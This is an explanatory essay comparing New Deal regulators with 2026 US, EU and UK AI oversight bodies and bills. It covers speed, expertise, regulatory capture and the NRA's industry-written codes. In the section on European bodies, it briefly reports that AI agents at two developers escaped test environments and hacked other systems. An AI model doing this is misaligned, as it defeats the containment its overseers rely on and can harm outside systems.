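# Lessons from New Deal agencies for building AI regulators

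## What the New Deal built and why it is compared with AI regulation

The New Deal was President Franklin D. Roosevelt's programme of laws, relief spending and new federal agencies in response to the Great Depression. Most of its regulatory agencies date from 1933 to 1938, when Congress created or rebuilt about a dozen bodies to oversee banking, securities, farming, labour relations, coal, broadcasting, aviation and drugs. Several still operate, but some lost in court within a few years, and critics have accused others of serving the industries they oversaw. The period interests people designing oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) because they too may have to build a regulator quickly, for an industry whose technology few officials understand.

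### The situation in 1933

More than 600 banks failed in an average year during the 1920s, and the closures caused little concern. Most of the banks were small and rural, and the prevailing view was that the banking system was stronger without them, according to a history by the FDIC, the federal corporation that has insured American bank deposits since 1934. Then 1,350 banks suspended business in 1930, 2,293 in 1931 and 4,000 in 1933. The encyclopedia entry *Banking Panics (1930–1933)* puts the total for the four years at more than 9,000, about 30 percent of the banks that existed at the end of 1929. Depositors lost $540 million in 1933 alone.

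By Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March 1933, every state had declared a bank holiday, an order closing banks or limiting withdrawals. Visitors in Washington for the ceremony found notices in their hotel rooms saying that nobody would accept checks drawn on out-of-town banks. Five days later, the House of Representatives passed an emergency banking law without amendments after 40 minutes of debate, reportedly with only one copy of the bill in the chamber.

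The collapse of the securities market left a separate grievance over how bankers had sold stocks and bonds during the boom. A Senate inquiry led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed their practices. *Banking Crisis of 1933*, another encyclopedia entry, gives the example of National City Bank, which repackaged bad loans as bonds and sold them to unwary investors, a practice that was technically legal. Meanwhile, more than 13 million people, around a quarter of the workforce, had no job, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes in its history of how American agencies have dealt with new technology.

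The government facing all this was small. The US Census Bureau (2003), in *Federal Government—Employment*, counts 591,000 civilian employees of the executive branch in 1933. The table's heading excludes postal workers, but the figures before 1940 almost certainly include them, because the total drops by a quarter that year, when the series changes source. Without the Post Office's 287,000 employees and the civilians who worked for the army and navy, about 203,000 people remained for everything else the federal government did. The same subtraction gives 426,000 for 1939. Fabricant (1949), in *Functions of Government Workers*, judged that the New Deal's new activities were a substantial factor, though not the only one, in the growth of government employment after 1933.

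### What Congress created

Roosevelt sent Congress 15 major proposals in his first hundred days. Lee (1982), in *The New Deal*, finds no overall plan behind them: one adviser wanted companies to form cartels, another wanted central planning, a third wanted to break up the big corporations, and Roosevelt showed interest in all three ideas, often at once. That helps explain why the new agencies took such different forms.

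| Date | Body | Form | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1933 | Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) | Bureau in the Department of Agriculture | Paid farmers to grow less, so that crop prices would rise |
| June 1933 | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Government corporation | Insured deposits and supervised state banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
| June 1933 | National Recovery Administration (NRA) | Executive agency under the president | Oversaw industry codes on prices, output, wages and hours |
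| June 1934 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Five-member commission | Enforced disclosure to investors and regulated stock exchanges |
| June 1934 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Seven-member commission | Licensed radio stations and regulated telephone companies |
| July 1935 | National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), after weaker boards of 1933 and 1934 | Three-member board | Ran union elections and ordered employers to stop unfair practices |
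| August 1935 | Social Security Board | Three-member board | Ran old-age insurance and supported state unemployment insurance |
| August 1935, again April 1937 | National Bituminous Coal Commission | Commission working with local boards of producers | Regulated coal prices and trade practices |
| June 1938 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an older body with new powers | Bureau in the Department of Agriculture | Examined the safety of new drugs before sale |
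| June 1938 | Stockbrokers' associations under the Maloney Act | Private bodies supervised by the SEC | Wrote and enforced rules for their members |
| June 1938 | Civil Aeronautics Authority, later Board | Five-member authority | Licensed airlines and regulated fares |

Congress had been using the commission form since 1887, when it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate the railways.

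### Five terms, with examples

A regulatory agency is a government body authorized by statute to make rules, inspect, license or punish in a given field. Bank depositors, for example, cannot inspect their bank's loans and would learn of trouble only when the bank closed. An agency's examiners inspect the loans on behalf of all depositors while the bank is still open.

An independent commission is an agency run by several members with fixed terms, whom the president could long dismiss only for causes stated in the statute. A farmer who thought a railway's freight rate unfair could complain to the ICC, and a president who disliked the commissioners' answer could not remove them for it. (In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this kind of protection.)

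Delegation is Congress's grant of rule-making power to an agency. Congress had forbidden "manipulative" and "deceptive" devices in securities dealing, for example, without listing them all, and the SEC wrote rules to fill the gap. James Landis, a former SEC chairman who had become dean of Harvard Law School, cites one of these rules in his 1938 lecture *Administrative Policies and the Courts*. A broker who is free to trade a customer's account at his own discretion can buy and sell constantly to earn commissions, and the rule barred trades in such accounts that were too large or too frequent for the customer's means. The nondelegation doctrine holds that the statute must guide how an agency uses this kind of power. The Supreme Court ruled against the NRA's statute under that doctrine in 1935.

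Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. It need not involve bribes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's 1971 explanation that a few firms with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than millions of consumers who each have a little at stake. Regulators also rely on the firms for technical knowledge, and staff move between the two. One example from the 1920s is the stockyards where farmers sold their cattle. Landis (1937), while still at the SEC, told Indiana lawyers that political pressure had placed the yards under an agency thought "more amenable to the interests of those who were to be regulated".

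State capacity is the staff, information and organisation a government has to carry out its laws. A promise of an old-age pension is worth little to a worker unless some office has a record of what that worker earned. According to Caputo, punch-card machines allowed the new social security system to register 26 million workers in its first four months.

### Landis and the Brownlow Committee

The best-known defence of the new agencies is Landis's short book *The Administrative Process*, which began as lectures at Yale in 1938. Landis had helped design the SEC and had served on it and on the older Federal Trade Commission. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) quotes the book's central claim, that the administrative process is "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes".

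Courts were inadequate, on this view, partly because judges are generalists. They meet an industry's problems one lawsuit at a time, as cases arrive, and can usually only compensate victims afterwards. In the Indiana speech Landis called Ivar Kreuger, the Swedish match magnate whose frauds had ruined investors across the world, "more to be feared than a runaway locomotive", because damages awarded later could not repair the harm such a man did. Preventing that harm required rules made in advance, but legislatures could not write enough of them, and Congress lacked the time and technical knowledge to keep revising them. Landis therefore wanted specialised bodies, each confined to one industry or one kind of problem, and thought many would be more efficient than few.

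Each body would make rules, investigate and decide cases. This combination was controversial because American constitutional practice normally gives those jobs to different institutions. Landis took the business firm as his model. A railway's managers handle both planning and discipline, and he thought its regulators needed a similar range of powers. The power to start cases could also help small investors. An investor who suspects that someone is manipulating a share price cannot afford to collect the proof, and a district attorney's office is unlikely to give the complaint much attention. An agency can investigate at its own expense, on behalf of every investor in the same position.

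Expertise was also Landis's reason for asking judges to defer to agencies. He argued that if specialists had found the facts by a fair procedure, a second finding by a court would add only delay. As evidence, he cited a telephone-rate dispute whose record ran to 36,893 pages, excluding exhibits, and disputes over the value of a utility's property that could last ten or fifteen years. But as Fuchs (1939) explains in a review of *The Administrative Process*, Landis wanted the legislature to settle disputes in which whole classes of people hold rival principles, because an agency would lack the authority to get its answer accepted.

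Roosevelt's own advisers had already argued nearly the opposite. The President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937), usually called the Brownlow Committee, described the independent commissions as a headless "fourth branch" of government. It said that Congress could not supervise them effectively, the president could not direct them, and courts could rule only on whether they had acted legally, yet voters blamed the president for policies he did not control. The committee also objected that the same commissioners acted as prosecutors and judges, so their decisions might simply rationalise their original accusations. It counted more than a dozen such commissions and expected forty to fifty within a decade.

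It proposed moving each regulator into a cabinet department and splitting it into two sections. One section would write rules, investigate and prepare cases, and would answer to the department's secretary and so to the president. The other would decide the cases, and its members would serve long terms and keep their protection from dismissal. Congress did not move the commissions into the departments.

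Landis answered, in Fuchs's summary, that a department's control would be mostly nominal. A cabinet secretary has too many duties to supervise a regulator closely, and the bureau chief who does the real work lacks the public standing that makes a commissioner answerable. Landis also argued that separate judges would not help much, because in most cases the power to do good or harm lies in the decision to prosecute.

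The President's Committee on Administrative Management cited the Secretary of Agriculture's regulation of stockyards as work that a department was generally agreed to have done well. Landis, however, saw it as a case of an industry getting the regulator it preferred. Both could be right, since a regulator may run smoothly because the industry is content with it.

Neither argument rested on much evidence about results. The committee granted that the commissions had so far been honest and competent, but objected to their structure. Landis was predicting what specialists would do if politicians left them alone, and his later work weakens that prediction. In a report to President-elect John F. Kennedy, Landis (1960) listed delay, cost, personnel and ethical conduct among the regulatory agencies' problems. Cuéllar writes that by then Landis had come to accept a larger role for the president in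 coordinating the agencies. Cuéllar also faults the 1938 book for adding little to the understanding of tunnel vision, an obvious risk in an agency that studies a single industry. The book gives a strong reason to create expert agencies but a much weaker one to trust them to stay expert and public-spirited.

### Why designers of AI oversight look back

Few writers directly compare New Deal regulators with a future AI regulator. Caputo comes close with the "capability-accountability trap," in which a government needs experts to deal with a complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to check what the experts do. But Caputo's proposals concern agencies that use AI in their own work. Carvão and colleagues place the New Deal in a short history of American regulation and separately describe why AI is hard to regulate. Early on, officials can still change a technology's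 course but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched. The case for the comparison is mostly an inference from three similar circumstances.

Speed is the most obvious reason for the comparison. Caputo counts more than 20 new agencies in 1933 and 1934. Deposit insurance became law in June 1933, three months after the bank holiday, and Congress set coverage to begin the following January.

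Before 1933, the people selling a bond often knew far more about the borrower than any official or buyer did. ANCHOR, an online history resource, says that with the Securities Act of 1933 bankers lost "their monopoly on information". AI developers have a similar advantage today because they train and test a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

Public alarm is a weaker parallel. In 1933 it was strong enough to defeat the banking lobby. The president of the American Bankers Association called deposit insurance "unsound, unscientific and dangerous", and the Treasury secretary opposed it. Senator Carter Glass disliked it too, but let it into his own banking bill. *Business Week* reported that no one in Washington could remember an issue on which the country had been so united. Those voters had lost money or knew someone who had. Much of the alarm about AI concerns harm that has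 not happened. Carvão and colleagues, for example, point to a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such fear may be less effective than anger about past losses in getting a bill passed over an organised industry's opposition.

Five tests make it possible to compare agencies that did such different work.

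1. Did it start work on time? Haste in passing a law achieves little if the first rule or inspection comes after the damage.
2. Did its staff know enough? They needed to be able to check what firms told them, and to get information that firms would rather have kept.
3. Did it survive in court? An agency can keep its name and lose its powers. Caputo recalls that adverse rulings had reduced the ICC by the late 1890s to "a mere collector of data", and Congress took until 1906 to begin repairing it.
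4. Did it resist capture? The telling cases are decisions in which the industry and the public wanted different things.
5. Did it last? Survival is easy to measure and easy to overrate. An industry may defend an agency because it finds the agency useful, so a long life counts in a regulator's favour only if it also passes the fourth test.

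## The AI oversight bodies that exist and are proposed in late 2026

Congress has not yet made any federal agency responsible for examining advanced AI models before release. A new regulator would start from what the government has now, which is a small office that tests models by agreement with developers, an executive order requesting early access to some models, and a list of promises from six companies. In summer 2026, officials also held back several models without a settled procedure for doing so.

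### CAISI

The testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match the president's preferred term for AI.

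CAISI has no statute of its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include helping industry write voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task can conflict with testing, because a harsh finding about an American model would give foreign regulators a reason to act.

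Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. CAISI also had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release, and nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings.

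CAISI's budget is small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration's AI plan assigns to the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISI. Companies rarely lobby for more funding for a body that examines them, but they may find CAISI easier to support because it cannot order them to do anything.

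The centre's staff is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider it some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November NIST's own director was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

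In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre's web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the order either came after that assessment or allowed work on foreign models.

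Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress test results, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding.

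The arrangement gives the president the control the Brownlow Committee wanted, but CAISI's test results have none of the protection the committee wanted for decisions in individual cases.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may also help the government choose those partners.

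An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies must do the work with money they already have. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

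The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. CAISI, the civilian office with the most testing experience, makes no decisions under the order. The agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

Another objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. The Brownlow Committee made a similar complaint about commissioners who prosecuted cases and then judged them, though less is at stake here.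 If the NSA wrongly finds that a company has crossed the threshold, the company is only invited to share its model. Missing a company that has crossed it is worse, since the government would then not ask to see a model it ought to test.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the scheme works. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it.

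### The models held back in summer 2026

Within weeks of disclaiming any licensing power, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic had to take them offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and CAISI's head took part in technical meetings, but the test results apparently had little effect. The Treasury secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore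 access.

So even without a regulator, developers faced a veto with no published threshold, after a process in which personal access counted for more than test results. A statute that named the decision-maker and the grounds for refusal would restrict companies, but it would also protect them from this kind of improvisation. The episode also supports a case against rushing to pass a licensing law, because officials who can already stop a model in an emergency may have less need of one quickly, provided they are willing to use that power again.

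### The accord and Clayton's task force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

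A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force deals with the signatories. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its job is to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, so they end on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

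The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published those listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

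The pattern resembles the oversight of listed companies' accounts, which also involves internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But here each company picks its own auditor a month before its own standards are due, the auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. Under these terms, an auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, but would have much less basis for finding that the rules were too weak.

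### The European and British bodies

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 and said in May that the office would employ more than 140 people. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The office had more than two years to hire and prepare before it could punish anyone. Its first serious cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for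 research covers such testing.

Britain opened its institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It cannot give developers orders, which makes it the closest foreign equivalent to CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at eight to one, but it counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, so both figures suggest a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The institute is also better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the country's cyber security agency. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Those reports show only what the companies chose to credit, and CAISI was under orders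 not to publish its own reports. Even so, the British record suggests that a well-staffed tester can be useful before it has any legal powers.

### The bills in Congress

The most modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of expert hires. Obernolte withdrew both amendments and conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure for either.

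The bill would keep CAISI's work voluntary. It would also allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would do little to protect a director the White House disliked, especially now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

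The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan (2026), would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million for its work. CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

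The draft would also have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, so this clause was a large part of the bill's value to companies. It also hurt the bill's chances the most, because most Democrats thought it was too broad.

In July the same two representatives joined Scott Franklin in introducing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would cover developers that spend heavily on AI research and would set their duties by size. Those duties include risk-management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Tying coverage to research spending spares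 start-ups, but it could also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a stronger model's outputs.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the government to test AI systems, and their bill (S. 2938) would create a federal programme to assess and monitor them. As introduced in 2025, the bill places the programme in the Department of Energy and forbids developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which the senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The bill comes closest to approval before entry, the rule that keeps a product off the market until a regulator has examined it. It would also need far more government testers than CAISI has now.

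House members have also begun to organise for the Congress that meets in January. George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are founding an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Neither body would regulate companies. But a permanent committee could learn enough to supervise a regulator, which the Brownlow Committee thought Congress could not do effectively.

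### Proposals from Anthropic

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web describes the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the state-law wording, which it called "not precise enough". A court would give developers a neutral judge, but it would be hard for the government to show that a model nobody has used yet poses an "imminent" risk.

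Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block both risky training and releases. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, though Newsweek reports that he would be open to a verifiable one if it were "truly global" and included China.

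Both proposals are open to the charge of regulatory capture, a phrase David Sacks used about the November plan. Representative Thomas Massie objected that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. The charge fits the leaked bill better, since the bill would have made the government's strongest power hard to use. The November plan would also bind Anthropic, quite tightly in places, but it could still favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford evaluators and delays. Another plan, "FINRA for AI", would have an industry body write the rules.

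| Proposal | Who would decide | Main power | Who would test, and known funding | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, under the commerce secretary | None over companies; testing stays voluntary | CAISI, with $20 million a year authorised | Left to separate bills |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, moved out of NIST | License auditors; require developers to hire one | Private auditors; $100 million authorised for CAISI | Temporarily overrides certain AI laws |
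| FRONTIER Act | Congress, by setting duties according to developer size | Require audits, risk plans and incident reports | Independent auditors | Replaced by uniform national standards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Bar deployment by developers that do not take part | A federal programme | No override |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators without a licence | Overrides some laws; wording under revision |
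| Amodei's outline | The government | Block risky training; require a wait between models | Outside testers, some of them inside the companies | Amodei supports state as well as federal rules |

Funding is the least settled part of these plans. Of the two bills that would expand CAISI, one would authorise five times as much spending as the other, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Private auditing moves much of the cost off the federal budget. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as expected under the accord, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client.

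None of the bills now before Congress is likely to pass in its present form. They lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, can also veto whatever passes. If the six companies meet the accord's deadlines, each will have its own safety standards in place by the end of January, and legislators in a hurry may find it easier to adopt those than to write their own.

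## The National Recovery Administration: rules written by industry in haste, 1933–1935

The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June 1933, left each industry to draft its own rules on prices, output, wages and hours. The rules became law once the president approved them. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) oversaw the work for just under two years, until the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935.

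Industrialists blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition, and since late 1931 they had been asking for relief from the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to agree on prices. The National Industrial Recovery Act suspended those laws for firms that followed an approved "code of fair competition". In return, every code had to set minimum wages and maximum hours and recognise workers' right to organise. Supporters thought better-paid workers would spend more and revive demand, although firms that were free to fix prices could charge those workers more.

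*State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982) describes how heavily Roosevelt relied on General Hugh Johnson to build the agency. Johnson had served on the board that mobilised industry in the First World War and knew the heads of many large companies.

### From draft to law

The NRA began by sending businesses pamphlets on how to write a code. Taylor's *Cartels or Fair Competition?* describes the steps that followed. An industry's trade association submitted a draft to an NRA deputy administrator, who judged whether it fairly represented small firms, large firms, workers and consumers. The NRA then held a public hearing where any interested party could testify. The final draft went to Johnson and then to the president, though from the end of 1933 Johnson could approve the codes of smaller industries on the president's behalf. After approval,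 a code authority ran the code, collecting figures from firms and looking into complaints.

The pencil makers, whose code Taylor picked at random from several hundred, submitted their draft on 23 August 1933. Their factories were running at 35 percent of capacity, and their association, the Lead Pencil Institute, blamed cheap, low-quality pencils. The draft specified the length and diameter of a pencil and the maximum size of its eraser. It gave each factory a maximum share of sales, allotted nothing to new factories, and barred firms from bidding for one another's workers. It also required firms to charge 25 cents more per gross for sharpened pencils. The Institute's accountant would audit every firm each quarter to catch cheating.

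NRA officials disliked codes that openly fixed prices, but 451 codes had much the same effect by requiring firms to file their prices with a central office and give notice of any change. A firm that wanted to undercut its rivals therefore had to warn them, and they could match the cut before it won any customers. Many codes also limited supply. Taylor counts 91 codes with production quotas, and the steel code barred its members from building new blast furnaces.

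More than 700 applications for codes arrived in the first six weeks. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, cite the historian Donald Brand's view that officials could not review every clause, so the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written. The major industries had codes by October 1933. According to Skocpol and Finegold, more than 500 codes eventually covered about 96 percent of American industry; Taylor and Klein count 765, including supplementary codes. The sixth volume of the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934) prints 42 codes from the first sixteen days of February 1934, some for trades as small as witch hazel and shoulder pads.

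Johnson had to assemble a staff just as quickly, and it grew to more than 3,000. Most of the deputy administrators came from business, and some came from the industry whose code they were negotiating. The government knew little more about how industry worked than it had during the First World War, and few of its officials had any experience of regulating industry. The trade associations had the industry data, and only they could readily run a code.

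Association staff and company executives filled most of the seats on the NRA's code authorities. A board of leading industrialists inside the NRA usually nominated even the "government representatives". Labour was represented on fewer than 10 percent of the first code authorities, and consumers on about 2 percent. Unions were in a poor position to demand more. *The National Industrial Recovery Act in Comparative Perspective* (1994) notes that they enrolled fewer than one in ten potential members in 1931. Workers and consumers could still testify at the hearings, but without an organisation behind them they had little chance of challenging an industry's account of its costs.

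The haste soon hurt businesses too. The NRA had accepted almost any group that called itself an industry, so codes overlapped. A single firm could owe fees to several code authorities and receive conflicting orders from them. Large firms fought small ones over the rules, and chain stores fought independent shops. The NRA had drawn its staff from the businesses involved and could not settle these disputes with any authority.

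### The cotton code

Self-regulation had one of its better chances in cotton textiles. The Cotton Textile Institute, the industry's trade association, had led the campaign for industry rules backed by law, and in July 1933 the industry's code was the first to win approval. The Institute set up the code authority, which for about a year made the mills follow the code and limited the involvement of government officials.

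But it could not stop the mills from producing too much. Unsold cloth piled up and threatened profits. Under the code, the makers of each type of cloth had to initiate any cuts in production, and they did so only after most of them were already in trouble. By the summer of 1934 the Institute's officials understood that they needed experts to watch the statistics and order cuts earlier, but they appointed none. According to the historian Louis Galambos, whom Skocpol and Finegold quote, the officials feared that such experts "might end up being government experts", which the manufacturers were determined to avoid.

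A sixteen-day strike by 376,000 textile workers shut down the industry in twenty states in 1934 (Cuéllar, Levi and Weingast, *Twentieth-Century America as a Developing Country*, 2020). The code authority was badly placed to settle such a dispute because the employers' association had set it up. The code remained law until May 1935, but it did not stabilize the market or prevent labor conflict.

The cotton code failed even though the industry was well organised and had largely got what it asked for. The code's managers had the information they needed to prevent a glut, but no one had the power to act on it against the mills' immediate wishes.

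### The Blue Eagle

In July 1933 most industries still had no code, and Roosevelt wanted people back at work at once, so he asked individual employers to sign a temporary agreement. It limited hours and set a minimum wage of 35 to 40 cents an hour, more than common labourers earned on average. Employers who signed could display a blue eagle with the slogan "We Do Our Part". Once an industry had its own code, the eagle showed that a firm was following it.

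Consumers signed a matching pledge to support NRA members, which in practice meant boycotting everyone else. Firms could also lose the eagle for buying from suppliers without one. Johnson toured the country with motorcades and brass bands, and a parade in New York that September drew two million supporters. When Henry Ford refused to sign the car makers' code, newspaper editorials attacked him as unpatriotic, and Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Maine announced their state governments would stop buying Ford vehicles.

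Johnson chose to rely on public pressure, and said that losing the eagle was "more severe than any puny fine". Legal enforcement was slow. The NRA did not set up its Compliance Division until October 1933, four months after the Act passed. The division had about 1,400 staff in 54 offices, but the local offices could only explain the rules and threaten further action. A case began with a written complaint, followed by a visit from a field officer and an invitation to discuss the matter with the local director. Only the national director in Washington could impose a formal sanction, after a closed hearing. Even then, a firm that had broken its code could keep its eagle by signing a promise to comply.

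If the firm broke that promise, the owner received a telegram with an order to hand in the eagle at the post office. The first telegram to make national news went to Theodore Rahutis, a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, who had broken the rules on wages and hours and promised to put things right. The Act also allowed fines of up to $500 for each day of a violation, or six months in prison. But the NRA could not impose these penalties itself and had to refer cases to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

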